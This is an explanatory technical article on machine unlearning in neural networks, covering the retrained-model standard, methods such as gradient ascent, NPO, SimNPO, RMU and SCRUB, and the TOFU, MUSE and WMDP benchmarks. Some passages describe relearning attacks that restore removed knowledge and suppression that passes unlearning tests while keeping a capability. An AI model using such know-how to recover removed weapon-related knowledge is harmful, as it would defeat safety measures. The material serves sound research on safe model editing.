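# How machine unlearning methods compare inside neural networks

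## What unlearning is and what it is compared with

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a neural network without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the name in 2015. Most early work responded to privacy law, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). A person may have the right to make a company delete their data, and the company may already have trained a model on it. Researchers now also use the term for removing copyrighted novels, poisoned training data, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

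Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs with 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as airplanes. They then tried to make it forget 500 of the images, which were 10% of a single class in one version of the experiment and 1% of the whole collection in another. Those 500 images are the forget set, and the other 49,500 are the retain set. The classifier trained on all 50,000 is the original model, and an unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model. A classifier trained from scratch on only the retain set is the retrained model. Utility is how well a model still does on everything it was not meant to forget.

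*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a similar test case for language models. The researchers had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained a language model on these. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, any information the model has about them must have come from those questions and answers, which is never certain with a real person.

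### The retrained model as the standard

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal in one line:

U(M, D_f) ≈ A(D_r)

Here D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. A is the training procedure, which takes data and returns a model, so A(D_r) is the retrained model. M is the original model, and U is the unlearning procedure, which takes M and the forget set and returns the unlearned model. Many methods also use the retain set. The difficulty lies in the approximate equality (≈) between the unlearned and retrained models.

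Training involves chance. It starts from random values and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different networks. For this reason Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare distributions of models. Unlearning is exact when training on an example and then unlearning it gives the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. A common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. For every set R of possible models it requires

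Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions coincide. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow other measures of distance, including ones that compare only the models' outputs, provided that the baseline is always retraining without the forget set.

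An unlearned model can meet this standard and still classify some of the forget set correctly, because a network that never saw a particular airplane may well recognize it from other airplanes. Even on a forget set of deliberately atypical airplanes, the retrained model of Siddiqui and colleagues got about half right, so an unlearned model that got none right would have lost too much accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues measure how much there is to remove with Feldman's memorization score, which is the probability that a model gives an example its training label when the example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair" scores high, since no model would give that answer without having been trained on it. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero, so a model needs little or no change to unlearn a forget set of them.

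*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same model, so in principle one could "unlearn" without changing anything. It concludes that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm, not for the finished network. Tests on a network can still show that unlearning failed, if the network behaves in a way that retrained networks do not, but they cannot prove that it succeeded.

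### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining from scratch is the simplest form of exact unlearning, but it takes the most computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the training data into separate shards, training one network per shard and combining the networks' outputs by vote. A deletion request requires retraining only the network whose shard held the example. They also added each shard to training slice by slice and saved the weights before every new slice, so retraining could restart from the last save before the deleted example was added.

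With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the scheme was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, though starting from an already trained network recovers much of that loss. The scheme also has to be in place before training begins, so, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, nobody can apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

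Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and adjusts it, usually with a small amount of further training. Some methods come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the result is close to a retrained model, but nearly all of these proofs are for classifiers. For large language models, researchers mostly have to test the result, and the choice of test depends on what they were trying to remove.

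### Examples, classes and knowledge

When the target is a list of individual examples, the standard for comparison is clearly a model retrained without them. The standard is nearly as easy to define for a whole class, because the labels show which examples to remove. Someone who wants a classifier with no notion of airplanes can train one without the 5,000 airplane images.

A model retrained without the forget set is the wrong comparison when that set covers only part of what should be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three still recognizes circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the star, because stars were rare. If the aim was to remove circles and stars altogether, the right comparison is a model trained without any circles or stars. Triantafillou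 and colleagues also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete forget set failed badly when given only part of it.

When the target is knowledge or a capability, often nobody can list all the training data behind it. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of making a model unable to help build a bioweapon while keeping its general knowledge of biology. No clear line separates the two, and no one can pinpoint every training document that contributed. Bogen and colleagues ask what it would take to remove Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue removes far more than intended. For some abilities, it hardly makes sense to ask which data to remove. An image model's ability to detect edges could come from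 almost any of its training images, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of unlearning. They add that the forget sets used on large language models may not have been in the training data.

A model can also produce passages that never appeared in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages that the models could complete word for word, producing the next 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first 25. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some had near-duplicates or shorter fragments in the remaining data, and others followed a pattern that a model could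 continue, such as counting. Stricter filters, which also deleted partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exercise on another model, OLMo-2-1B, with 1,000 memorized passages, and a significant fraction remained extractable. So most of the 40% came from the first filter's narrow definition of a copy, which is the listing problem again for plain strings of text.

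Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should aim to match a retrained model. A retrained model may still answer the forbidden question from other sources, or make up an answer because the evidence is gone, and a company that has promised its model won't answer wants neither. Yoon and colleagues reply that controlling outputs is a legitimate but different goal, and they would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing whole concepts. In ordinary usage, "unlearning" still covers both. If no one can afford to retrain a very large model, Yoon and colleagues say researchers should name a substitute, such as a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set, and state what it fails to capture. Studies that use small classifiers or data about invented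 authors avoid this problem because retraining is affordable in those cases.

### The parts of a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those sums, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the neurons compute for a particular input, and a layer's representation of that input is the pattern of activations that encodes it.

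Training needs a loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One step of training moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small constant. Fine-tuning is more of the same, starting from a trained network and usually on a smaller dataset. One can picture a network with a million weights as a point in a space of a million dimensions, called weight space. Training moves the point, and so does unlearning.

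Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much of the other's value it receives. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately by applying one set of weights, then a nonlinear function, then another set of weights. Both parts add their results to the vector passed to the next layer.

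### Equal outputs, different insides

Many different weight settings give exactly the same outputs. The simplest example, in Zhao, Walters and Yu's survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), is to swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections. A layer of d neurons allows d! such orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains, so two layers of ten neurons allow about 13 trillion. Some weights can also be varied continuously without affecting the output. With the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged. In attention, one can transform the query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key weights. A large distance between two networks in weight space therefore does not prove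 that they work differently.

Reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes, so these symmetries mostly make comparison laborious. It is harder to compare networks that produce the same outputs in different ways. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs an example from noisy units that compute parity, or whether a count is odd or even. One network feeds its signals back in a loop and the other is a simple chain, but their input-output behavior is identical at the moment of response, so no number of input-output tests could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit separates them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials. But if several units go unrecorded, even an endless recording reveals only the product of their reliabilities, not the reliability of each unit.

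These are toy networks, and the tests used on unlearned models cover only a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, which is far weaker than a guarantee of identical behavior. For example, two unlearned language models may get the same score because both fail every question about an invented author. One may have lost the link between the name and the facts, while the other may still retrieve the facts in its middle layers and block them just before the output.

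### Three meanings of "removed"

Information can be gone from a network in at least three senses, and papers on unlearning do not always specify which.

The weakest form of unlearning is suppression, in which the model no longer produces the material in response to the tested prompts. Training the model to refuse achieves this, as does filtering its output, which leaves the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter for Spiderman must have learned what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole still contains that information.

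Next is unreadability, which means that no one can recover the information from the activations. Whether this holds depends on who is reading and with what tool. Some methods for erasing a concept guarantee only that a linear classifier cannot find it, so a more flexible classifier might still succeed.

The third is equivalence to a retrained model, the standard in the formula above. It makes the strongest claim of the three about training data, but meeting it does not guarantee meeting the other two. The retrained models of Liu and colleagues met it by construction and still recited 40% of the deleted passages. A method that scrambles a model's activations whenever an invented author comes up may make the facts both unspoken and unreadable, but still leave the model unlike any retrained one. A retrained model would treat the author's name like any other unfamiliar name.

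Yoon and colleagues describe a case where a model achieves suppression but is far from equivalence. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company then teaches the model to refuse every problem in that collection, the model will pass any unlearning test built from the collection but keep the whole improvement. A model retrained without the solutions would lack whatever skill they had added.

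One way to check whether a model still holds the forgotten material is a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model briefly on further data to see whether the material returns. Any network can learn the material afresh, so Siddiqui and colleagues give the retrained model the same extra training. They count as a failure of unlearning only what the unlearned model recovers beyond what the retrained model learns.

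## How the main unlearning methods change a network

Most approximate unlearning methods fine-tune the original model on a loss, and they differ mainly in where they compute it. Output-level methods use the probabilities the network gives to answers or classes. Representation-level methods use the activations of a chosen layer. Weight-level methods mask, shrink or subtract the weights directly. These labels describe where the training signal starts, but the change may occur elsewhere, because a loss on the outputs has a gradient for every weight in the network.

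The best-known methods date from before 2025, but researchers still use them as baselines. Cheng and Amiri's *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) studies gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on language models, and random labeling, bad teaching and saliency unlearning on classifiers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new method with RMU, which dates from 2024.

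Many of the methods fit one template, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

minimize E_forget[ℓ_f] + λ · E_retain[ℓ_r]

where E is an average over the forget set or the retain set, ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the forget loss and the retain loss, and λ sets the balance. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p_θ(y|x), where p_θ(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to answer y on input x. Most of the invention has gone into the forget loss.

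### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent (GA) runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers −log p_θ(y|x), and GA raises it by minimizing

L_GA = E_forget[ log p_θ(y|x) ]

Gradient ascent (GA) raises the loss on the forget set, which is meant to roughly undo what training did. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran GA alone on TOFU, a dataset of invented authors, and utility quickly dropped to zero. The unlearned model briefly moved closer to the retrained one, then away again. When the forget set was 1% of the data, the two were closest at the sixth gradient step. Models trained much further produced gibberish.

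The arithmetic of the output layer explains why. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so the push fades as p approaches 1. GA pushes the score down by the same amount, so its push grows as p falls, from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, and then stays close to 1. Since log p has no lowest value, GA can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier, where the gradient on an already forgotten input x is roughly x, so every further step moves the weights by about the same amount.

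GA also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. It raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the alternatives that were already most likely gain the most. An answer about an invented author is also mostly ordinary words and grammar, and GA makes these less likely along with the facts. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) give this effect on ordinary language as a reason why forgetting may unavoidably reduce some general ability.

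In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated where in the network unlearning does its damage. At each step, they took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on chosen data. A negative value means that the step makes the model worse on those data. They ran GA on Llama-2-7B, with 5% of TOFU as the forget set. The value for the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the value for other data fell by a similar amount at about the same time. Most of the effect was in the first third of the layers, and the middle and deep layers showed much less. The final layer, which produces the scores, also kept a large value, perhaps because rescaling the scores keeps lowering the GA loss. The measure is a first-order approximation and the detailed analysis covers a single model, but the results fit the idea that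 GA distorts features in the early layers that the model uses for all text.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the retain loss. If g_F is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set and g_R the gradient on the retain set, Bu and colleagues write the step direction as

c · g_R − (1 − c) · g_F

Training moves the weights against this direction. Setting c = 0 gives GA, c = 1 gives plain fine-tuning on the retain set, and c = 0.5 gives the usual GradDiff. NegGrad+ applies the same idea to classifiers, using a constant α to balance the two losses (*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, 2025). Siddiqui and colleagues alternated between the two losses instead of adding them, because that gave better test accuracy and lower accuracy on the forget set.

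A step can still raise the retain loss even when the objective includes a retain term. Suppose the retain gradient g_R has length 1, the forget gradient g_F has length 10, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Then the dot product of g_R with g_R − g_F is 1 − 5 = −4, so the step raises the retain loss. Bu and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length first. In this example the dot product becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and in general it can't be negative, so the step never raises the retain loss to first order. Another option is to keep the model's whole output distribution on retain data close to the original model's. With NPO as the forget loss, Wang and colleagues found that this protected retained knowledge more strongly than the ordinary retain loss did.

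GradDiff should therefore keep repairing shared features while it pushes the forget-set outputs down without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that this repair wasn't enough on TOFU, where GA's match to the retrained model still peaked and then collapsed, even with a retain loss added.

### Wrong labels and teacher models

A forget loss can also have a definite target. Random labeling fine-tunes the network on the forget set with false labels, usually together with correctly labeled retain data. Siddiqui and colleagues drew a new random label for each image at every step. With K classes, the average gradient on the score for class k is then p_k − 1/K, which reaches zero when the network gives every class the same probability (10% each for CIFAR-10). Training can settle there, whereas GA never settles. But if the aim is to match a retrained model, this target is wrong, because a retrained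 model would recognize many of the deleted airplanes.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to replace each forget-set answer with "I don't know". Wang and colleagues found that this worked only in the early steps and could then strengthen the material it was meant to remove. When the small model Phi-1.5 was trained to forget 1% of TOFU, their score for how much it retained of the original answers rose from 0.60 to 0.85. One likely reason is that the loss covers only the words of the refusal, so training does not make the rest of the old answer less likely once someone supplies its first few words. The predicted internal change is a new route from the question to a refusal, with the old answer still in place.

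SCRUB, which *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) introduced, takes its targets from a teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and the student starts with the same weights. The method measures how far apart their outputs are by the KL divergence,

KL(t ‖ s) = Σ_k t_k log(t_k / s_k)

where t_k and s_k are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class k. It is zero when they agree. SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set that increases the divergence and a pass over the retain set that decreases it. The retain pass also includes the ordinary loss on the correct labels, as the equations in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) show.

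The gradient of the divergence on the student's score for class k is s_k − t_k. If the teacher gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99 and the student is already down to 0.01, the forget pass still pushes with a strength of 0.98. SCRUB's forget loss therefore has the same flaw as GA's, since it keeps pushing hard after the student's prediction has changed. The retain passes counteract this push, and training stops once the error on the forget set has risen without harm to the retain set. If the forget-set error has gone too high, rewinding can bring it back down. Zhang and colleagues doubt that unlearning should maximize this divergence at all. In their language-model experiments, it exploded under GA but settled at a moderate level under NPO, and NPO gave much better answers.

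Bad teaching trains a student network to match the original model on retain data and an incompetent teacher, such as a network with random weights, on the forget set. Both parts of the training can reduce a divergence between student and teacher, so both have an end point. An untrained classifier mostly guesses, so bad teaching and random labeling should produce similar flat outputs on the forget set. Neither loss measures the features underneath, and a network can flatten its outputs by changing how its last layers use those features.

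### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a method for training chat models on human preferences. That method, direct preference optimization, takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the one they rejected, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer and treated every forget-set answer as a rejected one. The loss is

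L_NPO = −(2/β) · E_forget[ log σ(−β r) ]

r = log p_θ(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x)

Here p_ref is the original model's probability for the answer, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-ratio r starts at 0 and becomes negative as the model forgets. Unlike GA's loss, this loss cannot fall below zero.

To get the gradient, one needs only that the derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z). By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to r is

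−(2/β) · σ(β r) · (−β) = 2σ(β r)

The original model is frozen, so r changes only through log p_θ. The gradient is therefore

∇L_NPO = E_forget[ w · ∇log p_θ(y|x) ], with w = 2σ(β[log p_θ(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x)])

GA's gradient is the same expression with w fixed at 1, so NPO is GA with a weight on each example that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Training starts at a log-ratio of 0, where w = 1, so the first step is exactly a GA step. With β = 0.1, w falls to about 0.24 at a log-ratio of −20 and about 0.013 at −50. A 40-token answer reaches −20 when each token becomes only about 1.65 times less likely on average, although the whole answer is then nearly 500 million times less likely.

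The constant β sets how quickly w falls as the log-ratio decreases. With β = 0.5, which Wang and colleagues used on TOFU, w is below 0.0001 by a log-ratio of −20. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 for longer, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's gradient becomes GA's in that limit.

#### How slowly NPO diverges

NPO's weight w also determines how far the model drifts. If each GA step lowers an answer's log-probability by one unit, GA lowers it by 100 units after 100 steps and by 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Under NPO with β = 0.1, each step lowers it by w units instead, and w shrinks roughly exponentially as the log-probability falls. The total drop is therefore about 29 units after 100 steps and about 76 after 10,000.

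Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes. Their theorem compares how far t steps of size η carry the weights from where they started:

GA: between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n

NPO: between C₁√n · log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁√n · log(C₃ηt/n + 1)

Here n is the number of forget examples, and the C's are positive constants that differ between the two lines. In the proof, distance is how much a change in the weights alters the model's raw scores on the forget set. GA drifts in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO drifts in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The paper's phrase "exponentially slower" refers to this difference.

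The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than weights, that the examples are linearly independent and nearly at right angles to one another, and that their sizes and the starting weights stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes no retain loss and, for NPO, that η is at most 1. Twenty questions about the same invented author would not meet the right-angle condition, so the result is not a guarantee about language models. Even under these assumptions, NPO keeps drifting forever, only more slowly than GA. The pattern also appears when the assumptions don't hold. In one of the paper's simulations, with 200 forget examples and only 128 trainable weights, GA's outputs on retain data moved ever further from the retrained model's, while those of NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off.

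#### What the brake does in practice

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) tracked NPO's average w on Llama-2-7B and found that it fell to nearly zero soon after the first pass through the forget set. The loss and the amount of extractable material barely changed after that. On this reading, NPO is mostly GA with automatic early stopping, and it may stop before the forgetting is complete. Fan and colleagues found that w was concentrated around 1 during the first pass, which is when NPO lost the most utility. The two findings are consistent, since w barely slows the updates during the first pass and nearly stops them soon afterwards.

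Wang and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because w differs from one example to the next. It tended to be larger for examples whose removal did little harm to other knowledge, though these examples often also contributed least to forgetting. They also tried a simpler fix, which multiplies GA's push on each token by a power of the token's current probability. On TOFU, this removed about as much as GA and kept far more utility. Even plain GA did more good than harm when they carefully controlled its extent, which suggests that its main problem is the missing brake.

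When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss used with NPO from 0 to 2, the unlearned model came closer to the retrained one even on the forget set. At a weight of 5, it moved away again. They suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. The resulting model answers questions about a forgotten author in fluent sentences with wrong details, much as a retrained model does.

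#### SimNPO

SimNPO removes the reference model. Fan and colleagues object that NPO judges forgetting only by distance from the original model, so it pushes just as hard at first on an answer that the original barely knew as on one it had memorized. Long answers also pull harder than short ones, since log p_θ(y|x) is a sum over tokens. SimNPO's loss replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

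L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · E_forget[ log σ(−(β/|y|) log p_θ(y|x) − γ) ]

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is a margin, normally zero. If q is the typical (geometric mean) probability per token, the multiplier on GA's gradient becomes

w′ = (1/|y|) · 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

With β = 2 and the length factor left out, an answer the model has learned well (q = 0.9) gets a multiplier of about 0.90, and one it has barely learned (q = 0.1) gets about 0.02. NPO would give both a multiplier of 1 at the first step.

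Fan and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model trained on sequences built from ten different symbols. The model had to retain one group of sequences and forget two others. When the sequences in one forget group were 5 symbols long and those in the other groups were 20, NPO damaged the retained group more than SimNPO did for the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences. In another run, they left one forget group out of the original training, so the model had nothing to forget there, and NPO again treated the two forget groups less evenly than SimNPO did. On TOFU, NPO matched the retrained model less well on the shorter half of the answers than on the longer half.

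The name SimNPO covers more than one procedure. Fan and colleagues combine the SimNPO loss with a retain loss, while *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without one. Two studies that report results for SimNPO may therefore have changed their networks quite differently.

### Steering the activations

Li et al. (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as a way to make language models worse at questions about biological and cyber weapons. It lets the model's outputs alone and sets a target for the activations of one layer, ℓ:

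L_RMU = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h_orig(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, h_orig(x) is the original model's vector for the same text, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far along u to push the activations, and α is the weight of the retain term. On forget data, the gradient with respect to the activations is 2(h − c·u), which shrinks to zero as the activations reach the target c·u, so this loss also has an end point.

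An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a direction computed from two contrasting prompts. The researchers took the original model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", subtracted those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed the forget-set activations along the difference. They found that updating only layer ℓ and the two layers before it was enough, which saved memory on large models. General encyclopedia text also worked better as retain data than text from neighboring subjects, which tended to reteach what they had just removed.

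RMU does not need a random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used RMU to steer the activations of two 7-billion-weight models toward a direction associated with truthful answers. The models still unlearned, and they also did better on a test of truthfulness. Unlearning seems to depend on moving the activations out of the region where later layers can use them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, and attributes the model's wrong or nonsensical answers to that lower confidence.

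A loss at layer ℓ has no gradient for any later layer, so the later layers keep their original weights. If RMU works as designed, texts on the forbidden subject should all produce nearly the same activations at layer ℓ. The later layers should still hold whatever they held before, but they should no longer receive their usual input for these texts. Whoever runs the method chooses how widely the change spreads through the earlier layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, tunes the target layer and the set of trainable layers separately.

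It is less clear which layer works best. Dang and colleagues found RMU less effective in middle and later layers. Wang and colleagues tried three depths in Llama-2-7B on TOFU and got the best results in the middle. They also found RMU very sensitive to c, and a badly chosen value could even work against forgetting. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so activations usually get longer with depth, and a push that is large relative to the activations in early layers may be small in later ones. To address this, Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU scales the push to the length of the original activations, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes. The apparent conflict between the two groups' results may come partly from how each chose c.

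Circuit breakers also change activations, but without a common target. On forget data, they reduce the cosine similarity between the current and original activations, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. On retain data, they keep the distance from the original activations small, as RMU does. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted the method from language models to their image classifiers and applied the loss at two layers. The activations for each forget example can turn in their own direction, so they need not bunch together. At a cosine of −1, the new vector would be the original with its sign flipped, which would still carry all the original information. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of a related method, MLP Breaking, that avoids this because its penalty vanishes once the new activations are at right angles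 to the old ones.

Output-level and representation-level methods may change a network in more similar ways than their losses suggest. Xiao and colleagues applied GA to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the activations moved mostly along the few directions in which they already varied most. They report the same pattern for the other losses they tested.

### Choosing or shrinking weights

Saliency unlearning (SalUn) first looks for the weights that matter most to the forget set. It computes the gradient of the forget loss at the original model and marks the weights whose gradient is larger than some threshold. It then runs random labeling with the usual loss, and so the usual target for the outputs, but updates only the marked weights. Keeping the other weights fixed limits both the side effects and how far the unlearned model can move from the original.

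Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) has no forget loss. It scores each weight by its Fisher information,

F_i(D) = E_D[ (∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

which is the average squared effect of a small change in weight θ_i on the log-probability of the right answers in dataset D. When a weight's score is much higher on the forget set than on the retain set, SSD multiplies the weight by a number below 1. Siddiqui and colleagues followed this with fine-tuning on the retain set, which the original method doesn't include, to give it a better chance of recovering test accuracy. SSD should remove whatever depends on weights that serve mainly the forget set. It scores each weight separately, though, so it may miss information that is spread thinly over weights that the retain set also needs.

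Some methods don't use the forget set. They fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights, intended to shrink weights that the retain data don't use. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, pushes each weight toward zero in proportion to its size. An L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values, pushes large and small weights toward zero equally, so small ones can reach exactly zero. Siddiqui and colleagues call the L2 version catastrophic forgetting and the L1 version L1-sparse. They also tried changing the weights directly, such as by halving all of them or setting a random 20% to zero, and then fine-tuning on the retain set. Their own methods, Weight Distortion, Weight Dist Reg and CBFT, are designed to move the model far from its original weights.

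Task-vector subtraction treats unlearning as arithmetic. One fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set, so that it knows the material even better, and calls the change in weights the task vector. The unlearned model is then

θ_unlearned = θ_orig − a · (θ_tuned − θ_orig)

for some positive number a. If the fine-tuning consisted of a single small step, the task vector would be that step, and subtracting it would be exactly one step of GA. With longer fine-tuning, the method extrapolates in a straight line from where the copy went, and never checks what the model does at the new point. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that it does not isolate the representations that hold the knowledge. It can fail badly. Fan and colleagues applied it to MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. On the news articles, the model's score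 for reciting the forget set word for word went up from 58 to 77, and on the books it stayed above 99.

### The methods side by side

The internal changes in the table are predictions based on each method's objective. A method may not produce them if training stops early or its constants are badly chosen.

| Method | Where the signal acts | Weights that may move | Retain data needed? | Predicted internal change |
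|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Outputs | All | No | Drift without limit, with damage to features that all inputs share |
| GradDiff, NegGrad+ | Outputs | All | Yes | The same drift on forget data, while the retain loss repairs shared features |
| Random labeling | Outputs | All | Usually | Flat or false outputs, perhaps over intact features |
| SCRUB | Outputs, relative to the original model | All | Yes | Forget-set outputs far from the original's, retain-set outputs close to them |
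| Bad teaching | Outputs, relative to two teachers | All | Yes | Near-guessing on forget data, perhaps over intact features |
| NPO | Outputs, relative to the original model | All | Usually | GA's change at first, then almost none |
| SimNPO | Outputs | All | Usually | Like NPO, with more of the change on short or well-memorized answers |
| RMU | Activations of one layer | Usually that layer and the two before it | Yes | Forget inputs bunch together at that layer, and later layers stay as they were |
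| Circuit breakers | Activations of chosen layers | Layers up to the deepest chosen one | Yes | Forget activations turn away from the originals, each in its own direction |
| SalUn | Outputs, through a mask on the weights | Those with large gradients on the forget set | Usually | Random labeling's change, confined to part of the network |
| SSD | Weights | Those that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set | Yes, to score the weights | Weaker connections that served mainly the forget set |
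| L1 or L2 decay with fine-tuning | Weights and retain-set outputs | All | Yes | Slow loss of whatever the retain data don't use, with many exact zeros under L1 |
| Task-vector subtraction | Weights | All | No | One straight shift away from the fine-tuned copy |

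## What the benchmarks measure and how far their scores can be trusted

Unlearning benchmarks almost entirely measure a model's outputs, meaning the text it writes, the option it picks, or the probabilities it assigns. They can't confirm the internal changes that each method's objective should produce. The three main benchmarks for language models are TOFU, which tests facts about invented authors; MUSE, which uses news articles and novels; and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Studies of classifiers mostly use small image collections.

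### TOFU

TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The standard forget sets cover 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 questions. For comparison, researchers train a reference model on the remaining authors only.

The basic measure is the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to a wrong answer and to the right one:

r = p(wrong answer | question) / p(right answer | question)

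The wrong answer has the same structure as the right one, which is a paraphrase of the training answer, so memorized wording alone doesn't help much. TOFU uses several wrong answers per question and adjusts for their length. The value of r is far below 1 if the model encodes the fact and near 1 if it doesn't.

Papers report the truth ratio, r, on different scales. According to *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), *TOFU* uses the smaller of r and 1/r, so a score of 1 means no preference either way. On that scale r = 0.5 and r = 2 both become 0.5, although the model favors the right answer in the first case and disfavors it in the second. *OpenUnlearning* instead uses 1/(1 + r), where 0.5 means no preference and values near 1 mean that the model has learned the fact.

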